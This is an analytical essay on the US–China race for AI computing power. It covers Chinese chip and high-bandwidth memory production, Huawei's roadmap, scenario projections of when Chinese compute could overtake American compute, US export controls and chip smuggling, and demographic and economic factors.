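China is more self-sufficient in other chipmaking equipment than in lithography. The memory-chip maker YMTC bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers before 2022 and is now moving towards factories that use mostly Chinese tools. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports a forecast that China will be 66% self-sufficient in advanced chips by 2035.

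### High-bandwidth memory

*High-bandwidth memory (HBM)* limits Huawei's output in 2026 more than anything else. It consists of stacked memory dies, and AI chips need it to run at full speed. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, but only 240,000, or 16%, will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory. The remaining 510,000 will depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before export controls took effect or have smuggled in since. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year.

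SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will expand its capacity for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Nvidia would then have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, falling to 11 times as much in 2028.

Epoch puts Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) two generations behind the frontier, while the analyst firm Futurum argues in *Escape Velocity* that China is only one generation behind, with the next, HBM4, due in 2027. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* puts CXMT three to four years behind the leading memory makers. But a company can ship a new generation of memory long before it can make it in large numbers, and Huawei's problem is mostly the quantity of HBM it can get. China could probably meet most of its own HBM needs by around 2030 if CXMT keeps to its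 expansion plans, although China would still make far less than South Korea.

### Packaging and Huawei's roadmap

Packaging is China's strongest step in chipmaking. Chinese companies have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and export controls don't cover most of the machines for the newest methods. Huawei therefore plans to make up for SMIC's less dense processors by putting more silicon into each package. Eventually it also plans to stack processors, which it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips in 2026 and plans the first stacked AI chip for 2030.

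Stacking makes the defect problem worse because both dies have to work. At Epoch's example rates, about half of stacks of two phone dies would work, but only about 1% of stacks of two 800 mm² dies would. Nvidia also expects to stack processors in 2028, two years earlier and with a much denser process.

Huawei's published roadmap lists one new generation of AI chips a year, from the Ascend 950 in 2026 to the 990 in 2030. Performance should double with each of the next two generations. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that in September Huawei brought the 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027. But SETN's *中國輝達？* (2026) reports that Huawei also cut the size of the largest system it will build with these chips, from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said capacity was too tight to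 meet demand even within China.

Even if Huawei delivers its roadmap, it will stay about four years behind Nvidia. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, will be the first Huawei chip to come close to the Nvidia B200 of late 2024. Nvidia's best chip today has about seven times the raw performance of Huawei's best, and Epoch expects that ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

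The most quoted forecast, from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, is that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) repeats these numbers to argue for tighter export controls. They are from a deliberately generous scenario in which Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. McGuire's central scenario has half as many chips, and Huawei's share of Nvidia's total is less than 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

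Epoch AI reaches similar results with a different method. It estimates how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Huawei can get from each source, works out how many chips that allows, and converts them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 equal 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028. Its total memory bandwidth, which matters more when a chip is running a finished model, would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028.

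Epoch also considered a very favourable case for 2030, in which China produces 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

These percentages compare two companies, not the total chip supply of each country. Epoch assumes Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power China makes, and China also buys foreign chips. The United States gets chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia.

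### When would the curves cross?

Dylan Patel gives the fullest set of national figures in a second interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90–100 in 2029. About 70% of current additions are in the United States and less than 10% are in China. He expects China to have at most 30 gigawatts in total in 2028, and to add 5–10 gigawatts of domestically made chips that year. He finds it reasonable that China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, partly with foreign chips. If most of the chips were domestic, those 50 gigawatts would be equivalent to about 20 gigawatts of American chips.

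Dylan Patel is much more optimistic about China than Epoch is. He estimates 5–10 gigawatts for China in 2028, which would be equivalent to 2–4 American gigawatts, or 3–6% of what the rest of the world adds. Epoch estimates Huawei's output using Chinese memory at 1% of Nvidia's. Patel's estimate is higher partly because he counts every Chinese chip company and every kind of memory, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

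The interview also leaves unclear whether China's 50 gigawatts in 2029 are part of the world's 90–100. If they are, the rest of the world would add about 45 gigawatts, down from 63 in 2028. Such a fall would be odd in a forecast of continued growth, so the example below treats the 50 gigawatts as extra. Its other assumptions are:

- The United States receives seven-ninths of what the world outside China adds, as it does now. This gives 35 gigawatts in 2027, 49 in 2028 and 74 in 2029.
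- American additions then grow by 15 gigawatts a year. Steady growth seems more likely than repeated doubling, because ASML's suppliers are preparing for only about 100 EUV machines a year by 2030.
- A Chinese gigawatt is worth 0.4 of an American one throughout.
- China adds 3 gigawatts in 2026 and 5 in 2027. In the fast ramp it adds 10 in 2028 and 50 in 2029, and additions then grow by 50% a year. In the slow ramp it adds 5 in 2028 and 10 in 2029, followed by growth of 30% a year.
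- At the end of 2025, the United States had 30 gigawatts and China 10, out of about 50 worldwide. No chips retire.

The table gives all amounts in American-equivalent gigawatts.

| | 2027 | 2029 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by the United States | 35 | 74 | 119 |
| Added by China, slow ramp | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Added by China, fast ramp | 2 | 20 | 68 |
| Ratio of additions, slow ramp | 17.5 to 1 | 18.5 to 1 | 13.5 to 1 |
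| Ratio of additions, fast ramp | 17.5 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Ratio of installed totals, slow ramp | 12 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
| Ratio of installed totals, fast ramp | 12 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

The speed of China's ramp makes no difference if AI arrives in 2027, because the ramp will have barely begun, but it makes a very large difference by 2032. In the fast ramp, China adds more computing power than the United States for the first time in 2034, and its installed total overtakes in 2037. China would probably take the actual lead between those years, since newer chips do far more work per watt and old ones eventually retire. In the slow ramp, China doesn't add more than the United States until about 2046, though a trend extended that far is very unreliable.

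The slow ramp is close to Epoch's favourable case. It gives a ratio of 17 to 1 in 2030, while Epoch's numbers imply a ratio between 12 and 19 to 1 if Nvidia's output grows by 50% a year after 2028.

Other assumptions move the crossing in the fast ramp by several years:

| Change to the fast ramp | Year China's additions overtake |
|---|---|
| None | 2034 |
| China's 50 gigawatts are part of the world total | 2033 |
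| A Chinese gigawatt is worth 0.8 of an American one by 2032 | 2032 |
| American additions grow by 25% a year after 2029 | 2037 |
| Chinese additions grow by 30% a year after 2029 | 2038 |

The unclear point in the interview halves the American advantage in 2029 but moves the crossing by only a year, so it matters less than the quality of Chinese chips. To reach 0.8 by 2032, China would probably need EUV machines or successful stacking years earlier than most forecasters expect.

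The fast ramp is also hard to sustain. China would have to add 380 gigawatts in 2034 alone. At the current American price of about $50 billion a gigawatt, that would cost $19 trillion, close to China's annual economic output today. Chinese equipment may be cheaper, and advanced AI might make the economy much larger, but without a change like these, the curves seem unlikely to cross as early as 2034. The late 2030s seem more plausible, and it is quite possible that the curves won't cross before 2045.

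Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts for about two months for the main training run of Claude Mythos. China already has enough compute for runs of that size, so its disadvantage matters more for experiments and for running AI systems that do research. In the fast-ramp scenario, the ratio of compute added in 2029 roughly converts to a lead over China of 7 to 14 months, and the ratio for 2032 converts to only 3 to 6 months.

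### A blockade or war over Taiwan

A conflict over Taiwan could change the supply of AI chips within months. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors mostly in Taiwan, so a blockade would stop most new supply to the United States. Chips already in data centres would keep working, but the United States would struggle to add more.

The effect of a blockade depends on when it begins. Suppose one lasts two years and cuts the total American chip supply to a fifth of its normal level, while China's fast ramp continues undisturbed. If it begins in January 2028, the United States would have 3.5 times China's installed compute at the end of 2029, compared with 6.7 times without one. If it begins in January 2033, the United States would have 1.4 times China's compute at the end of 2034, compared with 1.9 times. The earlier blockade shrinks the ratio by a larger proportion because the stock of chips is growing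 faster then, but the later one leaves the two countries closer to level.

New factories in the United States would reduce the loss of supply from a blockade. To keep adding more than China during one, the United States would need to get at least a certain share of its normal supply from outside Taiwan, equal to China's additions divided by normal US additions. In the fast ramp that share is 27% in 2029 and 57% in 2032, while in the slow ramp it stays below 8%. In 2025, TSMC said that about 30% of its capacity for chips of 2 nm and below would be in Arizona once its planned factories there were complete. That would be just enough for 2029, if the factories were finished by then, and far too little for 2032. American factories also need packaging plants and HBM to turn their wafers into AI chips. Much of the world's HBM comes from South Korea, and a regional war could cut off that supply too.

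A war over Taiwan would also hurt China's chip production. Chinese factories rely on imported light-sensitive chemicals and on ASML machines that need foreign parts and servicing, and a war would probably end those supplies. In 2028, that could stop the growth of China's chip production almost as completely as a blockade would stop America's. By the late 2030s, if China has its own lithography machines, memory and chemicals, a war would do much more damage to America's chip supply than to China's.

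## Do export controls favour the United States at every date?

The American export controls that began in October 2022 reduce Chinese laboratories' access to chips almost at once. But they also push Chinese buyers towards Huawei and give Beijing a stronger reason to fund chip factories, which could raise China's own output some years later. The controls might therefore lengthen the American lead if advanced AI arrives in 2028 but shorten it if advanced AI arrives in 2038.

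### Four years of rules

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington requires licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and American machines for making advanced processors and memory |
| July–September 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands start to license exports of advanced chip-making machines |
| October 2023 | Washington extends the limits to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first thresholds |
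| December 2024 | Washington adds high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more kinds of chip-making machine |
| January–May 2025 | The Biden administration announces worldwide limits on AI chip sales, and the Trump administration withdraws them before companies have to comply |
| April–August 2025 | The Trump administration blocks the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, then allows it in return for 15% of the revenue |
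| August–September 2025 | Chinese officials discourage purchases of the H20 and tell the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D |
| December 2025–January 2026 | President Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200 in return for 25% of the revenue, and the Commerce Department starts to consider licences case by case |
| November 2026 | Washington restricts the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad |

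Washington has loosened its limits on chips more than once but has mostly tightened its limits on chip-making machines. Beijing has turned down some of the chips on offer and was slow to let companies buy the H200. Washington still allows the H200 into China case by case, but Nvidia has stopped selling it under licence, as Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits.

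### The position in December 2026

Until 19 November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a Malaysian data centre. A rule that took effect that day is meant to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, according to its announcement (BIS, 2026).

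*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips that go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. Chip factories abroad also have fewer ways to show that a processor they make for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

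Reuters reported in *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) that Chinese AI companies had already been trying to rent more Nvidia-powered capacity abroad because they feared a crackdown. In *No Red Flags* (SemiAnalysis, 2026), Nanos, Patel and Sherman cite reports that Nvidia has since told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. They also point out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from China.

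Congress is close to adding three bills on chip controls to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Lawmakers moved to include three such measures in July, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the three bills, but none of them is law yet.

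- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also cover remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track the location of advanced AI chips or monitor their inventory.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

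As it stood in October, the MATCH Act would have barred ASML from selling or servicing machines in China and put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Negotiators have since softened the servicing rule, and Faisal reports that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines. That change could matter a great deal because SMIC makes its most advanced chips on ASML machines it already owns. A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department more powers over rented compute.

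### Smuggling

Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. On 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time Huang publicly acknowledged the problem.

Much of the Senate's questioning of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Huang had learned in 2024 that the American government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export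 controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A manufacturer can obey the rules while its customers, or their customers, break them, so Nvidia's compliance would not rule out diversion.

Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China's figure for the value of servers coming from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's figure for servers going to China, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan counts them by their first destination. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears only in China's figure. Many of these servers are ordinary ones that are legal to sell to China, but those arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they contain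 AI chips.

The public statistics show at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At current American prices, that would buy roughly a fifth of a gigawatt of finished data centre, or somewhat more if it were all spent on servers. The estimate of 1.5 gigawatts therefore depends heavily on earlier years and on SemiAnalysis's private data.

Kondi (2026) found similar routes in *Covert Compute*, a report for the research organisation C4ADS that used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace restricted chips to China. Some went to universities, some passed through Southeast Asia, and some probably came through a $4.6 billion chip importer that American officials were already examining.

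### What the leaks are worth in months

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected in 2025 how much compute the United States and China would each add in 2026. Scott Alexander reports the results in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If the United States also allowed large sales of advanced chips to China, the ratio would fall to about 2, and in one scenario with very large exports, China would add more than the United States.

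Under Alexander's rule, ten times as much compute gives a lead of 12 to 24 months, so we can convert these ratios into leads in months. But the ratios cover only new compute, and laboratories also use the chips they already have. The last two columns of the table assume that the United States started 2026 with 30 gigawatts and added 21, and that China started with the equivalent of 4 American gigawatts.

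| Scenario | Compute added in 2026 | Lead in months | Installed at the end of 2026 | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31 to 1 | 18–36 | 10.9 to 1 | 12–25 |
| Usual smuggling | 10 to 1 | 12–24 | 8.4 to 1 | 11–22 |
| Large chip sales | 2 to 1 | 4–7 | 3.5 to 1 | 7–13 |

Measured by installed compute, one year of smuggling shortens the United States' lead by only one to three months, and one year of large chip sales shortens it by another four to nine. If the same ratios of new compute held for several years, the lead would move towards the larger differences in the first pair of columns. All of these figures are probably too high, because the conversion seems to overstate today's lead.

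The middle scenario seems closest to what happened. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the American compute advantage at 9 to 1 in October. With 21 gigawatts of American additions, the Institute's ratios imply that smugglers would bring in about 1.4 gigawatts in 2026 alone. SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts appears to be a running total, so smuggling may have done somewhat less damage this year than the Institute expected.

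Better enforcement would cost little compared with the amounts at stake. Alexander notes that the bureau has about $50 million a year to counter smuggling, and that chip companies have lobbied against having to answer questions about where their products go.

### What would have to be true for controls to backfire

Export controls leave China with more compute only if they lead it to make more extra chips than it loses in imports. The loss of imports must raise Chinese investment above what companies and the state would have spent anyway. That investment must also increase chip output, even though other controls limit the supply of chipmaking machines. The extra output must then make up for the lost imports before advanced AI arrives.

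Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese factories add the equivalent of 2 American gigawatts in 2027, and that this amount would grow by 30% a year if China could buy foreign chips freely. Controls keep out 5 gigawatts of foreign chips in 2027 but raise the growth of Chinese production to 35% or 45% a year. The last two columns give the year from which China would be better off with the controls than without them.

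| Growth of Chinese production under controls | Foreign chips kept out | More new compute each year from | More compute in total from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% a year | 5 gigawatts every year | 2032 | 2035 |
| 45% a year | 5 gigawatts, rising 20% a year | 2035 | 2038 |
| 35% a year | 5 gigawatts every year | 2035 | 2039 |
| 35% a year | 5 gigawatts, rising 20% a year | 2042 | 2046 |

Controls help the United States in all four cases if AI arrives before 2032. China's total stock of chips takes longer to recover than the number it adds each year, because China first has to replace all the chips it missed. Controls help the United States at every date if they don't raise the growth of Chinese production, or if limits on chipmaking machines lower that growth by as much as lost imports raise it.

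An American advantage in the early 2030s might also outlast the chips that produced it. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute compounds, because a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods, increasingly with help from AI models. If so, controls would start to backfire later. The effect may be small if rivals continue to pick up new methods as easily as they do now.

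### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

China was pursuing self-sufficiency long before the controls. The state set up its main chip investment fund in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 industrial plan in 2015. Alexander argues that selling chips to China wouldn't end this effort, because Beijing can keep paying for domestic production even when cheaper foreign chips are available. China has repeatedly adopted foreign technology and then built its own versions.

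Beijing's behaviour in 2025 supports Alexander's argument. When Washington agreed to sell the H20, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, which protected Huawei's market without American controls. If Beijing would do the same with better chips, lifting the controls would not give China much more compute now or do much to slow its chip factories later. But Beijing might accept a much better chip, and the heavy smuggling shows that Chinese buyers still want such chips.

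According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Huang and other opponents of tighter controls argue that these would speed up China's path to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American compute. The memory maker YMTC's move from American equipment towards mostly Chinese tools is some evidence for the first claim. SMIC's record revenue is weaker evidence, because demand for AI would have raised it anyway.

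More demand can't raise China's output much now, because shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced processors already limit it. Extra revenue would matter more in the 2030s, when new factories and domestic chipmaking machines could let China use it to make more chips.

Alexander also describes a political version of the argument, in which chip independence may be something like Beijing's fifth national priority today and a very large American lead might make it the first. Alexander rejects this as too clever, since the United States would have to keep its lead small now to have a larger one later. But governments do react to threats, and a highly visible American AI breakthrough in 2027 could push China into a faster programme even if the controls stayed the same.

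Chinese executives mostly complain of a shortage of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, has said that restrictions on advanced chips are the company's main obstacle. According to Anthropic, an executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of receiving restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

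These statements are good evidence that the controls hurt now, because the executives know their own shortages. They are weaker evidence about the 2030s, because an executive who wants American chips has a reason to say that buying them would not harm Huawei. Conversely, Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials and state media call the controls futile in order to influence American policy.

### Who profits from each answer

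Nvidia would sell more chips if Washington accepted Huang's argument. According to Faisal, the company made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter, even though it has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. At the hearing, Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the Gain AI Act, an earlier bill to restrict chip sales, and that Huang now claimed to support such limits.

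Anthropic gains from tighter controls, because its Chinese rivals would have less compute and it needs many of the same chips they want. Anthropic also favours limits on the speed of frontier development, and Rhodium Group explains that the two positions are consistent because the United States can accept a slowdown only while China slows too. Anthropic's predictions of a short window therefore support both its business and its safety policy, much as Huang's predictions of Chinese self-reliance support Nvidia's sales.

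### A test with numbers to 2030

In early December Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, published estimates that allow a rough test of the argument. Rhodium compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. It modelled two policies, each with a weak and a strong expansion of China's own chip production. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies could rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under the strict one, Washington would stop smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licences.

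The months in the table come from Alexander's conversion and show how much longer the American lead would be under the strict policy.

| | Looser policy | Strict policy | Gain from the strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 3–6 months |
| 2030, weak Chinese production | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 6–13 months |
| 2030, strong Chinese production | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3–5 months |

The strict policy does better in every row. But each row is based on the assumption that American policy has no effect on how fast China expands its own production, which opponents of the controls dispute. If the strict policy alone turned weak Chinese production into strong production, the right comparison for 2030 would be a looser policy with weak production against a strict policy with strong production. Both give a ratio of 5 to 1, so the strict policy would gain the United States nothing over the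 looser one by 2030.

After that, export controls could do harm. Between 2027 and 2030, the ratio falls by about 25% a year on the strict path with strong production, and by about 11% a year on the looser path with weak production. If those rates continued, China would catch up in 2035 under the strict policy and in 2044 under the looser one. Three years is a very short base for a projection, but the result shows how large the delayed harm could be.

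This is close to the worst case for the controls, because it attributes all of China's expansion to them. State investment before 2022 and Beijing's refusals to buy make that unlikely. If strictness explained only half the difference between weak and strong production, the strict policy would still be well ahead in 2030, and the crossing would come later than in the worst case.

Rhodium's ratios also count a rented chip the same as one that China owns. Washington could cut off rented compute if an American company came close to automating AI research, but it couldn't take back chips that Nvidia had sold. A looser policy based on renting would therefore harm the United States less in a crisis than the ratios suggest, provided that Washington noticed in time and was willing to act. Rhodium thinks that fear of Chinese retaliation and rivalries in the White House will probably produce a muddled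 mix of the two policies.

### Too late for early dates and pointless for late ones?

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, has argued that chip policy might matter little regardless of when AI arrives. New factories take years to build, so if AI takes off before 2028, decisions made long ago have already settled where the chips will be. If AI develops gradually, it will spread everywhere before differences in economic growth give any country a decisive advantage, and the countries that use AI best will gain the most. In the meantime, chips will go wherever they are most profitable. A ban works like a large tax, which raises the price for Chinese buyers without stopping the trade.

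One critic who works on chip policy replied that this leaves out the years between the two extremes. China probably can't catch up in chipmaking before 2035, so controls could matter a great deal for any arrival before then. They needn't stop every chip to matter, because a country with ten times the compute could run ten times as many AI agents even if the two sides' models were equally good. The critic also took up Manheim's comparison with Russian oil. Sanctions haven't stopped Russia from exporting, but they forced it to sell at $15 to $20 a barrel below the world price through 2024 and 2025.

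Erich Grunewald also objected that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and ASML makes all the EUV machines, which gives governments far more control over chips than over oil. He added that a policy change in 2025 could affect Chinese AI models by 2027 if it covered chips, and by around 2030 if it covered chip-making machines.

Manheim accepted several of these points, agreeing that the choice between short and long timelines had been too simple and that chips are not an ordinary commodity, partly because a buyer can't check whether a foreign supplier has built in a hidden weakness. Manheim concluded that export controls probably do matter, though policies to move chip production to the United States might not. Manheim still expected that Chinese investment would overwhelm Western production if AI took off after 2035, and that a fight over hardware could damage the cooperation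 needed to keep AI under control.

Grunewald's delays also help estimate when the measures now before Congress would affect Chinese models. With the same two-year delay, a ban on chip sales that took effect in early 2027 would affect them in about 2029. But a ban on renting chips could work within months, because it would remove compute that laboratories already use. New limits on chipmaking machines would take until about 2032 to have an effect, and they would lose much of their force once China could make its own DUV machines in volume. Forecasters expect that between 2028 and the mid-2030s. If the early forecasts are right, the MATCH Act may have very little time to work.

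## Do economic growth, population and energy favour a different leader later?

Governments can change chip policy within months, and a new chip factory takes a few years to build. Populations, economies and power grids usually change more slowly. They will hardly differ from today's if AI automates its own research in 2027, but they could be quite different by 2045. China's shrinking workforce should help the United States, but China's economy and electricity supply are growing faster than America's, which should help China.

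### China's shrinking workforce

China had 851 million people aged 16 to 59 at the end of 2025, according to Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish news report *Çin'in başkenti Pekin'in nüfusunun üçte birinin 2035'te 60 yaş ve üstü olacağı*. Its total population fell by 3.4 million that year, the fourth annual fall in a row (Ganglani, 2026, *China's elderly now outnumber children for the first time*).

The number of workers in China will fall slowly until about 2030 and then much faster. An official at China's labour ministry projected that the country would have 830 million people aged 16 to 59 in 2030 and would then lose 7.6 million a year until 2050, according to the World Economic Forum's *China's working-age population will fall 23% by 2050* (2016). The United Nations' 2022 projections also show a rapid decline starting in the 2030s, the South China Morning Post reports, and the Lowy Institute's *Working-age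 population* uses them to estimate that China will have 120 million fewer workers by 2040.

| Millions of people | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, aged 16–59 | 843 | 792 | 716 |
| India, aged 15–64 | 1,007 | 1,051 | 1,106 |

The Chinese figures come from the 2025 count and the ministry's projection. The Indian figures assume steady growth between the 2024 and 2050 values in World Trade Scanner's *India vs. China Working Age Populations (2024–2050)*. The United States had about 220 million people aged 15 to 64 in 2023, according to *Global Working-Age Population Rankings by Year, 1950-2023*. That number should change little, because ageing should be roughly offset by growth in the total population, which the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* projects until at least 2054.

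George Magnus, an economist at Oxford University's China Centre, said that a 1% fall in the working-age population lowers GDP by about 1%, the Indian news agency ANI reported in 2022. Immigration, higher productivity or more work by women and older people can offset the loss. China's working-age population will shrink by about 0.5% a year until 2030 and 1% a year after that. By 2045 it will be 15% smaller than in 2027, though a rising retirement age should keep some people over 60 at work.

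AI research employs too few people for a 15% fall in the workforce to matter much. The number of talented students matters more, and China won't run short of them soon. It had about 18 million births in 2016 and about 8 million in 2025, so more than twice as many Chinese people will turn 20 in 2036 as in 2045.

China also trains many researchers who then work in America. In 2022 the think tank MacroPolo looked at the researchers behind the best papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found that 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Three years earlier, 59% had worked in the United States and 11% in China. If that shift continues, a later arrival date would leave the United States with much less of an advantage in talent.

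Beijing is also trying to stop people from leaving. After Meta bought Manus, an AI company whose founders had moved from China to Singapore, Beijing barred the founders from leaving China and ordered the companies to undo the sale, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026).

### The "peak China" argument

The American international relations scholars Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue in their book *Danger Zone* (2022) that China's power is near its peak. They say China rose quickly because it had a huge young workforce, cheap resources, competent government and easy access to foreign markets, and that it is now losing all of these. If they are right, China will be a weaker competitor in 2045 than in 2027, and the United States gains if advanced AI arrives later.

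Brands and Beckley also think that countries become most dangerous when they have been rising and expect to decline, because their leaders see a last chance to get what they want. So China might attack Taiwan in the 2020s instead of waiting. A later arrival of advanced AI would help the United States only if it got through those years without a war that cut off its chip supply.

Critics reply that China's growth has slowed but is still faster than that of the United States. The economist Nicholas Lardy argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that China's GDP had fallen relative to America's in dollars mainly because of inflation and exchange rates, and that China's economy had still grown faster after adjusting for prices. Researchers at the World Inequality Lab expect China's share of world GDP to decline only in the second half of the century, according to Outlook Business.

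Timing is the main problem with applying the argument to AI. China's workforce will shrink fastest after 2030, and its smallest groups of young people will reach adulthood in the 2040s. By then China may have its own chipmaking machines. The demographic decline will probably come too late to offset China's gains in chips and electricity before 2045.

### Economic size

International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts for 2026 put US GDP $11.2 trillion above China's at market prices but $11.7 trillion below it at purchasing power parity (PPP) (StatisticsTimes, 2026). GDP at market prices converts each country's output into dollars at current exchange rates. GDP at PPP applies the same prices everywhere, so a haircut counts equally in Shanghai and Chicago.

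GDP at market exchange rates is a better guide to how many foreign chips a country can buy, while GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP) is better for judging how many engineers, buildings and power stations it can pay for at home. The more of its AI supply chain China brings inside its borders, the more the PPP comparison matters.

ANI also reports that S&P Global Ratings forecasts Chinese growth of 4.4% a year until 2030 and 3.1% a year from 2031 to 2040. The table below uses those rates and an assumed US growth rate of 2.1% a year. For the 2040s, it uses an assumed Chinese rate of 1.8%, a further drop of 1.3 percentage points.

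| China's GDP compared with America's | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At market prices | 66% | 74% | 77% |
| At PPP | 140% | 157% | 162% |

On these assumptions, China's relative size would peak around 2040, and eighteen years of extra growth would improve its position by only about a sixth. A 10% rise in the yuan would change the market-price comparison more than the eight years from 2035 to 2043 would. GDP growth alone is therefore a weak reason to expect a new leader.

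Industry makes up a much larger share of China's economy than of the US economy. In the third quarter of 2026, industry and construction produced 35.5% of China's GDP, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *NSDP/SDDS for the People's Republic of China* (2026). The US share is a little under a fifth. China's industrial sector is therefore about a quarter larger than that of the US at market prices, even though its economy is a third smaller. China makes a little under 30% of the world's manufactured goods by value, and the US makes about a sixth.

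### Can AI revenue pay for more compute?

American companies spent $490 billion on AI in 2025 and Chinese companies spent $98 billion, according to JPMorganChase. That is about 1.6% of American GDP and 0.5% of Chinese GDP. If Chinese companies had spent the same share of GDP as American ones, they would have spent about $310 billion. Most of the gap therefore comes from the share of GDP that each country's companies spend on AI, which can change much faster than the size of the economy. These figures leave out direct government investment, which is an important part of China's spending.

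If returns are high, American spending on AI could fund itself, because AI companies can use their revenue to rent more compute, serve more customers and build better models.

Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic would need about 4 gigawatts of capacity to earn another $60 billion a year, or $15 billion per gigawatt. If every data centre earned as much and owners spent all the revenue on new capacity, at about $50 billion per gigawatt, capacity could grow by 30% a year. American AI capacity is growing by about 70% in 2026, so more than half of the money must come from elsewhere. Much of it comes from lenders, shareholders and the older businesses of companies like Google and Amazon.

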